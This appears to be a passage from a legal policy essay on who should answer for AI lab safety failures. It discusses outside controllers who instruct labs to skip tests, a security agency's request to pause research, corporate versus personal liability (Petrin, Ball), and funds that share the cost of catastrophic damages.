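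**A founder with no formal role at the lab** could breach the clause by sending one private message to a loyal researcher, if the lab acted on it. A public complaint that the lab had become too slow should not count, and in the United States a law that punished it would probably violate the right to free speech. Conversations over dinner are harder to classify. The clause says "instructs" and omits "wishes", the broader word in Australian law, so it would miss some founders whose staff try to please them. But it would also avoid punishing founders for what other people imagined they wanted.

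**A security agency** is the most awkward case. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team. The labs' joint statement on December 5 announced no pause. Under such a law, if they had followed the request, the agency would have had to file a record, which the regulator could keep secret. Restricting the work to a small team would count as stronger security, so it would need only the record.

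The pause itself would not be exempt, because the clause protects requests to delay a release but not requests to stop research. The clause excludes research on purpose, because stopping it can be dangerous if defenders need the results, and because an investor could otherwise tell a lab to pause its safety research. The agency could probably show that it had taken reasonable care. A state legislature could not fine a federal agency in any case, so only Congress could make these duties binding on it.

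### Should the company answer for everything?

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, suggests that AI may eventually push the law in the opposite direction, towards holding the company as a whole accountable, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal part.

Except under strict liability, courts have traditionally held a company liable by finding a person who did wrong and attributing that wrong to the company. If an AI system causes harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen, there may be no such person, and the claim fails. Petrin therefore proposes that companies owe their own duty to use AI safely, whether or not any individual made a mistake. Managers would answer mainly for setting up sound systems and controls, and much less for their part in particular decisions.

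Some court decisions already point that way. American judges have sometimes treated the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's own. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot gave a customer incorrect information. Petrin finds that courts in AI cases generally examine how an organisation designed and controlled its system. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies similar reasoning to crime, arguing that a company with a poor safety culture and no process for testing its products could count as reckless even if no individual was at fault. It accepts that legislatures would have to change the law first.

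Petrin presents this as a long-term prospect. For now, Petrin finds existing law mostly adequate, expects true gaps to be rare, and says that individual judgment "still reigns supreme" in directors' duties. Petrin also doubts that strict liability for all AI makes sense, because the risks depend so much on how the AI is used. That objection is weaker against the Future of Life Institute bill, which applies only to catastrophes.

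The argument is convincing when nobody decided to take the risk. An engineer who trained a model carefully should not go to prison because it later behaved in a way that no one could predict. But in Dana's case, someone gave a specific order to skip a specific test, and the difficulty is that she was outside the company. Petrin is writing about directors and officers, and giving less weight to their personal fault would not by itself shift any responsibility to the outsider who directed them.

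Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more practical reason to focus on companies. Labs update their models almost every week, so a law that regulates individual models soon goes out of date. The company stays the same, and its internal practices matter too. This is a good argument for applying the main safety rules to the lab, and it is compatible with another rule for people who tell the lab to break them.

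Ball's proposal would also let labs volunteer for certification by private bodies in return for protection from tort claims when customers misuse their models, for example to make a weapon. This protection could conflict with holding controllers accountable. A legislature that adopted the plan would need to withhold it from any controller who had told a certified lab to ignore its standards.

Company liability also fails if the company can't pay. A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier labs jointly cover catastrophic damages that exceed what one of them can afford, much as American insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, and labs would have a reason to watch one another. But Dana would still keep her profit, while the other labs paid for her decision.

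Company and personal liability can work together if the lab pays first and then recovers part of the money from whoever directed the decision. The Future of Life Institute bill has a similar rule for developers that contributed to the same harmful model. Victims can collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers then divide the cost according to how much each contributed. Extending the rule to controllers would spare victims from working out who gave the order, because the lab, which has the records, would have to prove it. A lab that still depended on Dana's computers would be reluctant to sue her, so the regulator, the lab's insurers or its liquidator should be able to bring the claim instead.
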